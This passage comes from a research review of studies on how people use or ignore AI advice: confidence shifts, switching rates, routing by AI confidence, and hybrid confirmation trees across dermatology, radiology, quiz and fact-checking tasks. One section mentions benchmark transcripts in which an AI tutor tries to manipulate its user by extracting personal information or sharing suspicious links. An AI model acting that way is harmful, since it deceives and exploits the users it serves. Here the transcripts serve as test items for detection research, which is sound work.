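The confidence ratings are better evidence that a verdict removes doubt. In Study 1, confidence averaged 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among people alone. This was a difference of about 12 points, while accuracy differed by only about 5. Confidence was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often. In Study 3, where people rated each answer, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong on that puzzle. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since the odds of being right were 22% higher for every 10 extra points of confidence.

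People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Study 1, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have affected how much trust they reported. The study also didn't record how sure people were before they opened the chat, so the result applies to people who trust AI, whether or not they were unsure.

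### Advice that contradicts the evidence

In an earlier experiment, *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) gave people advice on an uncertain decision with money at stake. Merely knowing that the advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, so it is harder to argue that they could not have known better. Their overreliance often led to worse results for them and for others affected by the decision.

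Under the switching rule, following advice against one's own assessment can be sensible. But these participants also had contextual information that contradicted the advice, which makes their decision to follow it harder to justify. In the film experiments, by contrast, most people had only a vague memory to weigh against the AI's answer.

### Confidence that people pick up from the AI

Most arguments for using an AI to break ties assume that people feel unsure about the questions they are likely to get wrong, and so know which ones to hand to the AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that an AI's stated confidence can affect how unsure people feel.

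In one experiment, 270 Americans judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the middle stage, they answered before seeing the AI's prediction and its confidence. The AI was right on 80% of these profiles, and its average confidence was also 80%. The participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

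During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. It stayed closer in the last stage, when they no longer had the AI, although the effect was weaker. Their accuracy did not change. Among people who learned after each question whether they had been right, the shift was smaller, and in the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

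Most participants (201 of the 270 in the middle stage) were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Raising their confidence towards the AI's therefore widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. More accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no detectable link in the later stages.

Someone in doubt can make better use of an AI's advice if her confidence reflects how often she is right. Suppose a woman judges 50 easy questions, where she is right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, where she is right 55% of the time. The AI is right on 80% of both. If she is more confident on the easy questions, she can keep her own answers there and follow the AI on the hard ones, for 85 right answers out of 100. If she has come to feel about 80% sure of everything, she can't tell the two kinds apart, and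 she will get 80 right if she always follows the AI and about 73 if she never does.

Li and colleagues did not show that this happens from one question to the next, because they compared each person's average confidence over 40 questions with the AI's average, and the correlations are between people. They also had no group that judged all 120 profiles without an AI, so practice alone may have made people more confident. They point out that some people who began above the AI's confidence became less sure, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. But people who start with unusually high ratings often give lower ones the next time anyway.

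If the effect is real, it also causes a problem for researchers, because the AI's confidence on earlier questions can influence even the confidence ratings people give before they see a verdict. A person who is guessing might then report that she is fairly sure, and the data would not show that she was undecided.

Among the people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well ended up with fewer right answers. But contrary to what the surrender view would predict, they were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the AI's confidence had made most of these people surer of themselves, so they took less of its advice.

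## The case that people use good AI advice too little

Some of Li and colleagues' participants took too little of the AI's advice. This is consistent with research on human advisers, which has mostly found that people hold on to their own answers too firmly. If people treat AI advice the same way, they lose more accuracy by ignoring good verdicts than by following bad ones.

### The discount on advice

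Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* calls this discounting the most consistent finding on how people revise their judgments. According to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), the average weight of advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, meaning that people move on average 20% to 30% of the way from their own opinion towards the advice.

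Giving advice too little weight reduces the accuracy of numerical answers less than it might seem. Suppose a person and her adviser are equally accurate, with independent errors. Averaging their two numbers halves her expected squared error. Giving the advice a weight of only 0.25 cuts the error to 62.5% of its original value, which is still three-quarters of the possible gain. She can't compromise in this way on a yes/no verdict. If the AI is more accurate than she is and she switches to its answer in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets only a quarter of what she would gain by always switching.

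An average weight of 0.25 may also come from people who rarely compromise. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a person sometimes ignores the advice, sometimes adopts it completely and sometimes compromises. Someone who keeps her own estimate three times out of four and copies the adviser's the fourth time has an average weight of 0.25. The average doesn't show whether she was unsure when she copied.

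The usual explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested what happens when people have no opinion to defend. Some participants could form their own estimate of a quantity, such as the calories in an orange, before they saw other people's estimates, while "blindfolded" participants could not. *Decision-making for a social world* reports that the blindfolded participants were more accurate because they weighed the others' opinions without bias, while the rest stuck to their own. A person who is torn is in a similar position to the blindfolded participants, so she would presumably discount advice less than someone with a firm opinion.

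### Algorithms that make mistakes

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Algorithms may lose theirs more easily than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

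A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still use it too little. For example, she may give a human adviser a weight of 0.2 and an algorithm a weight of 0.4. If the algorithm is so much more accurate than she is that it deserves a weight of 0.9, then 0.4 is far too low. She may also stop using the algorithm altogether after seeing it fail.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) saw something similar at a quiz tournament. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions the AIs could buzz in and answer on their own. A wrong answer could lose the team points, so the players were allowed to mute them. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was Christ, its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

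Muting was usually a good decision, though. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their AIs left on, and that 73% of the mutings came later than would have been best in hindsight. Dropping an algorithm after a bad mistake is not always a sign of aversion, because the mistake may show that the algorithm is poor at this kind of question.

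### What ignored advice costs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy is lost when people use good advice too little, using an image classifier that is now several generations old. Twelve German dermatologists, all coauthors of the paper, each judged 100 magnified photographs as melanoma or harmless mole, first on their own and later with the classifier's verdict and confidence on the screen. The dermatologists and the classifier disagreed on 37% of the images. The classifier was right on 27% of all images and the dermatologist on the other 10%.

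The dermatologists switched to the classifier's verdict 46% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong. For every 100 images, they rejected about 15 right verdicts and gave up about 4 right answers of their own. They also made little use of the classifier's stated confidence, which in disagreements averaged 65% when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Confidence averaged 63% for the verdicts they adopted and 54% for those they rejected, so they must have turned down many verdicts that deserved more attention.

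People judging used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made a similar mistake with a much newer AI. The 240 participants each saw 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. The AI was right on 75% of the listings. Participants went against it in 30.5% of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. Participants were right on 64% of listings, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the AI.

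In the second kind of question in Gor and colleagues' quiz, the team agreed on an answer, then saw both its AIs' answers, confidence and explanations before giving a final answer. These questions produced 1,440 decisions. The table shows the results of all three studies as errors per 100 cases.

| | AI alone | People with AI | Right advice rejected | Right first answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
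| Moles and melanomas | 82% | 74% | about 15 | about 4 |
| Used-car prices | 75% | 64% | about 21 | not recorded |
| Quiz questions | 59% | 82% | 2 or 3 | less than 1 |

The 59% is the accuracy of one of the team's two AIs, picked at random. The dermatologists and the quiz teams lost more by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. The car study doesn't allow this comparison because nobody recorded what participants would have answered without the AI.

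The quiz teams lost very little by rejecting good advice or following bad advice. They answered 81.7% of questions correctly, slightly more than the 81.2% on which the team or one of its AIs initially had the right answer. This is a good example of people using AI advice well, so it is weak evidence that people use it too little.

Gor and colleagues emphasise that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, but were misled in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. These percentages have different denominators. By the paper's definition, the 3.9% is a share of cases where the team's first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an AI's output. The 1.7% is a share of all cases where the team's first answer was right. (The paper gives 998 cases for the first group and 666 for the second, which is more than 1,440 in total, so the counts are only a rough guide.)

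In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had backed the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to give it up. A fairer comparison uses only cases where neither AI agreed with the team. In those cases, teams that were wrong kept their answer 2.0% of the time, and teams that were right gave theirs up 12.9% of the time (about 8 of 62 cases). The second figure is based on few cases, but it suggests that teams were, if anything, too quick to yield when both AIs contradicted them.

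Teams missed 0.7% of their chances when the two AIs agreed and 6.2% when they disagreed. They did worst in the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other was right. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, which account for about half of all the missed chances. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a sensible team might do the same, since two of the three answers it had, counting its own, were identical. They also write that teams were misled more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Their own table seems to contradict this, since it shows no team misled in any case where the AIs agreed.

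### Too little weight and still too much movement

The studies above count how often people reject good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the mistakes people make when they combine an AI's judgment with their own. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

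When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. On average, however, their estimates came no closer to the reference answers. The clinical history did help, reducing the average error by 4%. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before)

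Let b be the weight a person gives the AI's evidence and d the weight she gives her own. Someone who updates correctly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. In the model that fitted best, b was smaller than d, and d was close to 1. Radiologists in that model also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

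In this model, automation neglect alone cannot make advice harmful when d is 1. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough may miss some improvements, but any decision she changes is changed for the better. Treating the AI's score as independent of her own reading is more dangerous. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4). Taken alone, the AI's high score would multiply the odds by 4. But the score is largely based on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, raising the probability to 27%. If she treats the score as independent and gives it half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4) and ends at 33%, which is too high even though she gave the AI too little weight.

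Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct one mistake but could make the other worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources properly.

### Confident people and unsure people

An average over all cases can hide two opposite errors. Suppose a woman and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. She is confident on 50, where the AI is right 30 times, and unsure on the other 50, where the AI is right 20 times. If she always keeps her answer when she is confident and always switches to the AI's when she is unsure, she gets 20 right in each group. Her overall reliance looks about right, because she switches in 50% of the disagreements and the AI is right in 50% of them. But she would have got 60 right instead of 40 if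 she had switched only when she was confident.

Of the four studies, only two separate people's confident cases from their unsure ones. Maron and colleagues asked for a confidence rating on every image but published only averages, not how often dermatologists switched at each level. The car study did not ask about confidence listing by listing. Gor and colleagues do give a breakdown:

| | Confident teams | Unsure teams |
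|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong: missed the AI's right answer | 16.9% of 178 | 1.1% of 820 |
| First answer right: gave it up for a wrong one | 1.3% of 632 | 8.8% of 34 |

Confident teams mostly erred by ignoring the AI and account for about 30 of the 39 missed chances. Unsure teams hardly ever missed a right answer from the AI. They were more likely than confident teams to give up a right answer of their own, though this happened in only three of 34 cases (8.8%).

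The unsure teams were also right to be unsure. By these counts, their first answer was wrong in 820 of 854 cases, compared with 178 of 810 for the confident teams. Teams that had no answer, or were not confident in the one they had, adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. These teams gained a lot by deferring, but they already deferred so often that they could have gained very little by doing it more.

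Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance improved radiologists' decisions when they had been uncertain without it, but worsened their decisions when they had been highly confident that a finding was absent. The first result matches the quiz, but the second suggests that some confident radiologists changed their minds when they should not have. Some of this pattern could arise without AI, because a radiologist who gives an extreme estimate will often give a less extreme one the next time she reads the same X-ray.

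If the quiz is typical, people under-use AI advice mainly when they feel sure, so the remedy is to get them to take it more seriously then. That would do little for someone who is torn. But in Takayanagi and colleagues' share-price experiment, even in the less confident half of decisions, people went against the AI in 58% of disagreements. Many of them probably leaned towards an answer, whereas many of the unsure quiz teams may have had none.

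### When the AI is simply more accurate

Under-reliance will look large whenever the AI is much more accurate than the person, even if the person has no bias against it. Per 100 images, the classifier was right in 27 of its disagreements with the dermatologists, and they were right in 10. If they had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would have rejected 13 or 14 correct verdicts and given up 5 correct answers of their own. They actually rejected about 15 and gave up about 4, so the difference in accuracy explains most of the imbalance. If the dermatologists had been right in 27 disagreements and the classifier in 10, the same rates of switching to the classifier's answer would have led them to reject about 5 correct verdicts and give up about 11 correct answers, and researchers would have reported over-reliance.

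Studies of human advice have the same problem. *Context of advice* points out that when the adviser is an expert, someone who weighs the advice and her own opinion equally counts as discounting the advice. How much discounting an experiment finds therefore depends partly on how good an adviser the experimenters chose.

In the car study, accuracy rose when people simply followed the AI more often. Some participants saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the AI more. Yet people who could see the agreement followed right advice more often (80.0% versus 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). Their accuracy on those listings was 3.8 percentage points higher as a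 result. The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right on fewer than about 58% of the listings.

The objection is about the cause of the errors, and accuracy is lost whatever the cause. Still, people can be blamed for ignoring a more accurate AI only if they had reason to know that it was more accurate. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in advice experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can be very harmful. The dermatologists had less of an excuse, since Maron and colleagues had told them that the classifier was right about 80% of the time. But they did not get their own results until they had judged half of the images with its help, so they may not have realised at first how much better it was than they were.

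## Whether the AI is right on the doubtful cases

The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study knew roughly how accurate the classifier was, but that figure was an average over easy and hard images. Someone who defers to the AI only when she is unsure needs to know how often it is right on the cases she is unsure about.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A woman is sure of her answer on 70 of the questions and torn on the other 30, where guessing would get her about 15 right. What she gains by following the AI on those 30 depends on how many of its 20 mistakes are among them:

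| AI's mistakes among the 30 | AI's accuracy on the 30 | Right answers if she follows it | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 28 | +13 |
| 6 | 80% | 24 | +9 |
| 12 | 60% | 18 | +3 |
| 18 | 40% | 12 | −3 |

The AI is 80% accurate overall in every row. In the second row its mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, but in the last two they cluster on the questions she finds hard.

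How much the AI's errors cluster in the cases a person is unsure about depends on why she is unsure. If she is tired or never learned the relevant chemistry, that doesn't affect the AI. Her doubt is a reason to be wary of its verdict mainly when the case itself is unclear. People can often tell whether they lack knowledge or the case lacks evidence, so they need not treat all their doubts alike.

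The AI's overall number of mistakes also limits how much harm clustering can do. An AI that makes 20 mistakes in 100 yes/no questions can't do worse than a coin toss on any group of more than 40 of them, because it would have to get more than half of the group wrong. Someone who is often unsure therefore has some protection against the clustered mistakes of a fairly accurate AI, while someone who is unsure about only a few questions has almost none.

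### Giving people the cases where the AI's confidence is low

Some AI systems can indicate which of their verdicts are weak. Confidence-based routing uses the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence is high, and people judge the other cases without the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues, who call this hybridization, tried it on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies.

The researchers ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that failed a format check, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common rating became the verdict, and the share of remaining outputs with that rating became the confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs were "accurate" and 13 were "inaccurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The AI used only these two labels, so its confidence could not fall below 0.5.

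Unassisted raters, about five or six per sentence, judged the same sentences, and the researchers took the majority's answer. They then looked for the confidence threshold at which routing worked best, and settled on 0.62. The middle row of this table follows from the other two:

| | AI | Unassisted people, by majority |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 1,638 sentences with AI confidence above 0.62 | 92% | 82% |
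| 280 sentences with AI confidence of 0.62 or lower | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Taking the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences and the people's answer on the other 280 gives 89.3% accuracy, about 30 more right answers than the AI gets alone. This is complementarity, and it was possible because the AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the 280 than on the rest, while the people's was only 11 points lower.

The paper gives two figures for the people's majority-vote accuracy on the whole set, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, and does not explain the difference. This does not affect the routing result, which uses only the people's answers on the 280 sentences. The AI is also ahead overall on either figure. But if 84.7% is correct, people were right on about 87% of the other sentences, and their accuracy was 16 points lower on the 280 than on the others, rather than 11 points lower. The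 sentences that are hard for people and those that are hard for the AI would then overlap more than the table suggests.

A larger worry is that Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The best of many thresholds is likely to be one at which, partly by luck, the AI did badly and the people did well. The result is more believable because routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, and because it reached 90.3% at the same threshold of 0.62 in a later round with more practised raters. The new ratings rule out luck on the people's side but not on the AI's, since the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the method generalises.

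The levels are also dated. The AI was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, and the sentences come from replies written in late 2023 and early 2024. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on them, but that alone would not show whether people could catch the remaining mistakes.

### The AI's doubt and the person's doubt

The 280 sentences are the ones on which the AI's repeated checks disagreed. A rater uses the AI to break ties on sentences that she is undecided about, which may not be the same ones. She can be undecided about a sentence that the AI rates with a confidence of 0.95. If the AI is as accurate on such sentences as it was on the 1,638 above the threshold, following it would help her a lot.

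Even on the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right more than half the time, so a rater with no leaning either way might still gain a little by following it. A rater who leaned towards an answer should usually have kept it. In a second round, individual raters without assistance were right on 67.3% of these sentences. They were right on 71.3% of those the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so the raters and the AI had only a slight tendency to make errors on the same sentences. These figures imply that only the AI was right in about 17 of every 100 such judgments, and only the rater was right in about 24.

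Part of the overlap may have come from a lack of effort. When Jain and colleagues promised another unassisted group a bonus for accuracy, its members were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the group's overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

The same figures give a rough estimate for torn raters. The AI was right in about 64% of the cases where a rater was right and 53% of those where a rater was wrong. If torn raters are right half the time, and their right and wrong answers are otherwise like everyone else's, the AI would be right on about 59% of the low-confidence sentences that left them torn. The second assumption is doubtful, because sentences that leave raters torn probably differ from others in more than how often raters get them right.

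The AI was wrong on 12.3% of all the sentences. It could therefore have done worse than a coin toss on the sentences that left a rater torn only if those made up less than a quarter of the total. The published results do not give a tighter limit. Jain and colleagues recorded raters' confidence but did not analyse it, so their study does not directly test how raters used the AI's verdict when they were unsure.

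Two studies that did record people's doubt give more support for deferring to the AI, because in both it was good enough on the doubtful cases to help. When Gor and colleagues' quiz teams were unsure and adopted an AI's answer, it was right 73% of the time, although the teams could choose between two AIs, and their choice may have raised that figure. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance improved radiologists' decisions where they had been uncertain.

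### A test on a wider range of tasks

Jain and colleagues studied one task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, factual questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, with at least three people per question. The AI, GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5), answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

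The researchers used 40% of the questions to choose thresholds and to adjust the stated confidence to how often the AI was actually right. They measured accuracy on the other 60%, which is a fairer test than choosing and evaluating the thresholds on the same data. They left out 300 questions that the AI almost always got right. The main results therefore come from 952 questions, although the abstract mentions 1,886.

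On the doubtful cases, people were right 49.9% of the time by majority vote, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the best routing rules reached 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone is four questions. Under one of the two best rules, three of these came from a set of factual questions and one from graduate-level science, according to Xu and colleagues' breakdown by source. The result is compatible with no gain. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, which is no better than the usual rate of false alarms.

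The two rules that tied for best used the person's confidence as well as the AI's. One accepted the person's answer only if the person was confident and the AI was not. The other did so only if the AI's confidence was both below a threshold and no higher than the person's. Both rules seldom accept an unsure person's answer, so they resemble breaking ties in the AI's favour. A simpler rule that ignored people's confidence got only one fewer question right, which is too small a difference to show whether taking people's doubt into account helps.

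The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If that share also holds for the 952, a perfect router, which always picks the right answer when either has it, would have reached about 78%. If people's and the AI's errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong about 15% of the time (31.1% × 49.9%). Mixing easy and very hard tasks explains some of the gap between 8.9% and 15%, since neither people nor the AI did well on the hardest source, Humanity's Last Exam.

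People also had no advantage where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers picked out the questions with the lowest confidence from each source, 122 of them in the test portion. The table sets them beside Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences, with the last two rows worked out from the others:

| | Jain and colleagues, 280 sentences | Xu and colleagues, 122 questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 37.7% |
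| People by majority | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| One person | 67.3% | 28.4% |
| One person, where the AI was right | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| One person, where the AI was wrong | 61.5% | 19.3% |
| Only the AI right, per 100 judgments | 17 | 21 |
| Only the person right, per 100 judgments | 24 | 12 |

The AI was wrong on most of the questions in the right-hand column, but people would still have done better on average by following it than by keeping their own answers. Their answers were wrong even more often, and they did particularly badly on the questions that the AI got wrong. An AI's verdict is unreliable when its confidence is low, but anyone else's answer may be no better.

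The AI's confidence was also not always a guide to whether it was right. The abstract states that confidence was similarly distributed across right and wrong answers, but the results in an appendix by Xu and colleagues are more mixed. The appendix uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best version scored 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions, but every version scored about 0.5 on the 306 deception transcripts. Adjusting the confidence numbers can't fix a score of 0.5, because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones to begin with. Even 0.81 may overstate how well the method works, since some of it could come from differences between easy and hard sources, which would not help a router choose between two questions of the same kind.

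People and the AI made different mistakes on some of the deception tasks. In transcripts where an AI tutor tries to manipulate its user, people tended to catch attempts to extract personal information, while the AI tended to catch suspicious links. A router that sorted transcripts by type might do better than one that relied on confidence. But the AI was wrong on only 15 of these 100 transcripts, so a rule based on them would need testing on new ones.

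The participants were not specialists, and chemists or security analysts might have caught more of the AI's errors. Participants could also use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the "unassisted" answers may therefore have come partly from a chatbot, which would exaggerate how closely people's mistakes resemble the AI's.

In both studies the AI was more accurate than the people overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people have a harder time adding value when this is the case. Routing can still succeed if it finds a group of cases on which people are more accurate. Jain and colleagues found such a group, but Xu and colleagues mostly did not.

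### Whether people notice that an AI is weak

People who have no figures for an AI's accuracy might still sense where it is weak from its verdicts. In von Felten and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, participants used two AI tools for 60 patients each. The researchers trained one tool on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue fever cases. For the other, they kept only 5% of the cold and influenza cases, which made it diagnose dengue far too often.

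On the same test cases, the balanced tool was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. For the experiment, the researchers chose patients so that each tool was right on exactly half, so any difference in how people treated the tools came from the pattern of the tools' mistakes. Participants did not know how the researchers had trained the tools, but they had read that dengue is very rare in Europe.

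| | Balanced tool | Unbalanced tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 55% | 12% |
| Wrong advice resisted | 58% | 75% |
| Sum | 113% | 87% |

Participants evidently noticed something odd about the unbalanced tool, because they rejected most of its advice, but they did not work out which verdicts were wrong. They switched to the tool's answer for about 25% of its wrong verdicts and only 12% of its right ones, which is worse than switching at random. With the balanced tool, they did slightly better than random.

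The design partly explains the poor result, because dengue was much more common among the patients than the description had suggested. A participant who dismissed a dengue diagnosis because the researchers had described the disease as rare was reasoning well, but she would often have been wrong. The experiment shows that people can become suspicious of a whole system without learning where it fails, though they might learn this if they had accurate background information and saw the correct answer after each case.

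As participants saw more patients, their own answers also moved towards the unbalanced tool's, and they became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw its advice. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plans, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, people who work with a biased AI gradually start to make the same mistakes, and their first answers become less useful for checking its verdicts.

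### Letting separately made answers decide

If people can't tell an AI's good verdicts from its bad ones, they might do better to answer without seeing any. Berger and colleagues therefore recommend the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. On a yes/no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI.

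If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

where h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. With people at 70% and the AI at 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more than either alone. The people need to be right at least two-thirds of the time for it to match an AI that is right 80% of the time.

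Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The ten data sets cover diagnosis from skin images and colonoscopies, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. For each case, the researchers took every pair of people who had answered without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Where the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three.

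The tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate only where the AI is right on more than about 53% of cases. The AI was right on 77% of cases in the pooled data, but its accuracy could be above or below 53% on the cases that leave people in doubt.

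Beating advice is also easier than achieving complementarity. According to Berger and colleagues' averages, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. That gives about 21 right decisions, the same number as always taking the AI's verdict. On these rounded averages, the second person therefore made the tree no more accurate than the AI alone, though the tree did beat the AI in some of the data sets.

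As the 47% shows, cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too, so the independence assumed in the formula does not hold.

The tree also gives a guess the same weight as a firm opinion, which is a weakness when people are in doubt. Suppose both people are guessing, and the AI is right on 80% of such cases. The tree will be right only 65% of the time, because one coin toss decides whether the second person is needed and another decides any disagreement. People who used the AI's verdict to break the tie would be right 80% of the time. The three comparisons in which the tree did worse fit this explanation, since all came from the hotel-review data, where unaided people did hardly better than chance.

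A more skilled second person can solve much of this problem. In the five data sets where the researchers could sort people by skill, the least skilled third did 17 points better in a tree with a highly skilled second person than with AI advice. When the second person came from the least skilled third, people at every skill level did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. A clinic that sends disagreements to its most experienced doctor would therefore gain more than one that sends them to whoever is free.

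The comparison is a simulation in which nobody actually broke a tie. The "second person" had judged the case for another reason and did not know of any disagreement. A doctor who knows that she sees only disputed cases might look harder, or might start guessing what the AI had concluded. The tree guarantees that a person approves every decision, so the extra judgments may be acceptable where the law or professional duty requires such approval. They are harder to justify for a crowd worker checking one sentence out of thousands.

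### What data would settle the question

Researchers could test whether people are right more often if they defer to the AI when unsure. They would ask each person how confident she is before she sees the AI's verdict, then compare how often she and the AI are right at each level of confidence. The lowest level matters most for people who use the AI to break ties, and it should include cases where the person says she has no preference.

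Some of the data already exist. Jain and colleagues have around 10,500 ratings from their first unassisted group, and raters could give their confidence with each one. The AI judged all the same sentences, so a reanalysis could show how often it was right when raters were "not at all confident". Xu and colleagues collected a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every unassisted answer, for many more kinds of task. They sorted the questions by the AI's confidence in their published breakdowns, but sorting them by the person's confidence would address tie-breaking directly.

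New studies would be better with a random sample of ordinary cases, including enough doubtful ones for a reliable estimate. They would have to avoid choosing cases so that the AI is wrong on half of them. That design is useful for measuring how people respond to bad advice, but it sets the AI's accuracy in advance. If the AI is right on about 60% of doubtful cases, a study needs about 370 of them to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points. It would also have to use current models and people with the usual training for the task, because both affect which mistakes people and the AI share.

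How often the AI is right on doubtful cases will probably differ between tasks. If it is right on 75% of the sentences raters are unsure about, they should follow it when they can't examine the evidence any further. If it is right on 52%, following it gains them only two more right answers per hundred than guessing, and a better way of examining the evidence would help them more.

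## Whether evidence serves unsure people better than a verdict

To check a sentence, an AI finds web pages, picks out quotations, reasons about them and then gives a verdict. If the verdict misleads unsure people, designers could hide it and show only the evidence. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences their AI was least confident about.

### Ten versions of the screen

The ten groups of about 72 crowd workers saw different parts of the same AI output. The full version began with the reasoning, which split the sentence into separate claims and argued briefly about each. The verdict and the AI's confidence, such as "low (65%)", appeared below the reasoning. A numbered list of selected quotations, copied word for word from web pages, came next, followed by the AI's searches with links and snippets. Every assisted group also read warnings that the information could mislead them.

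The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
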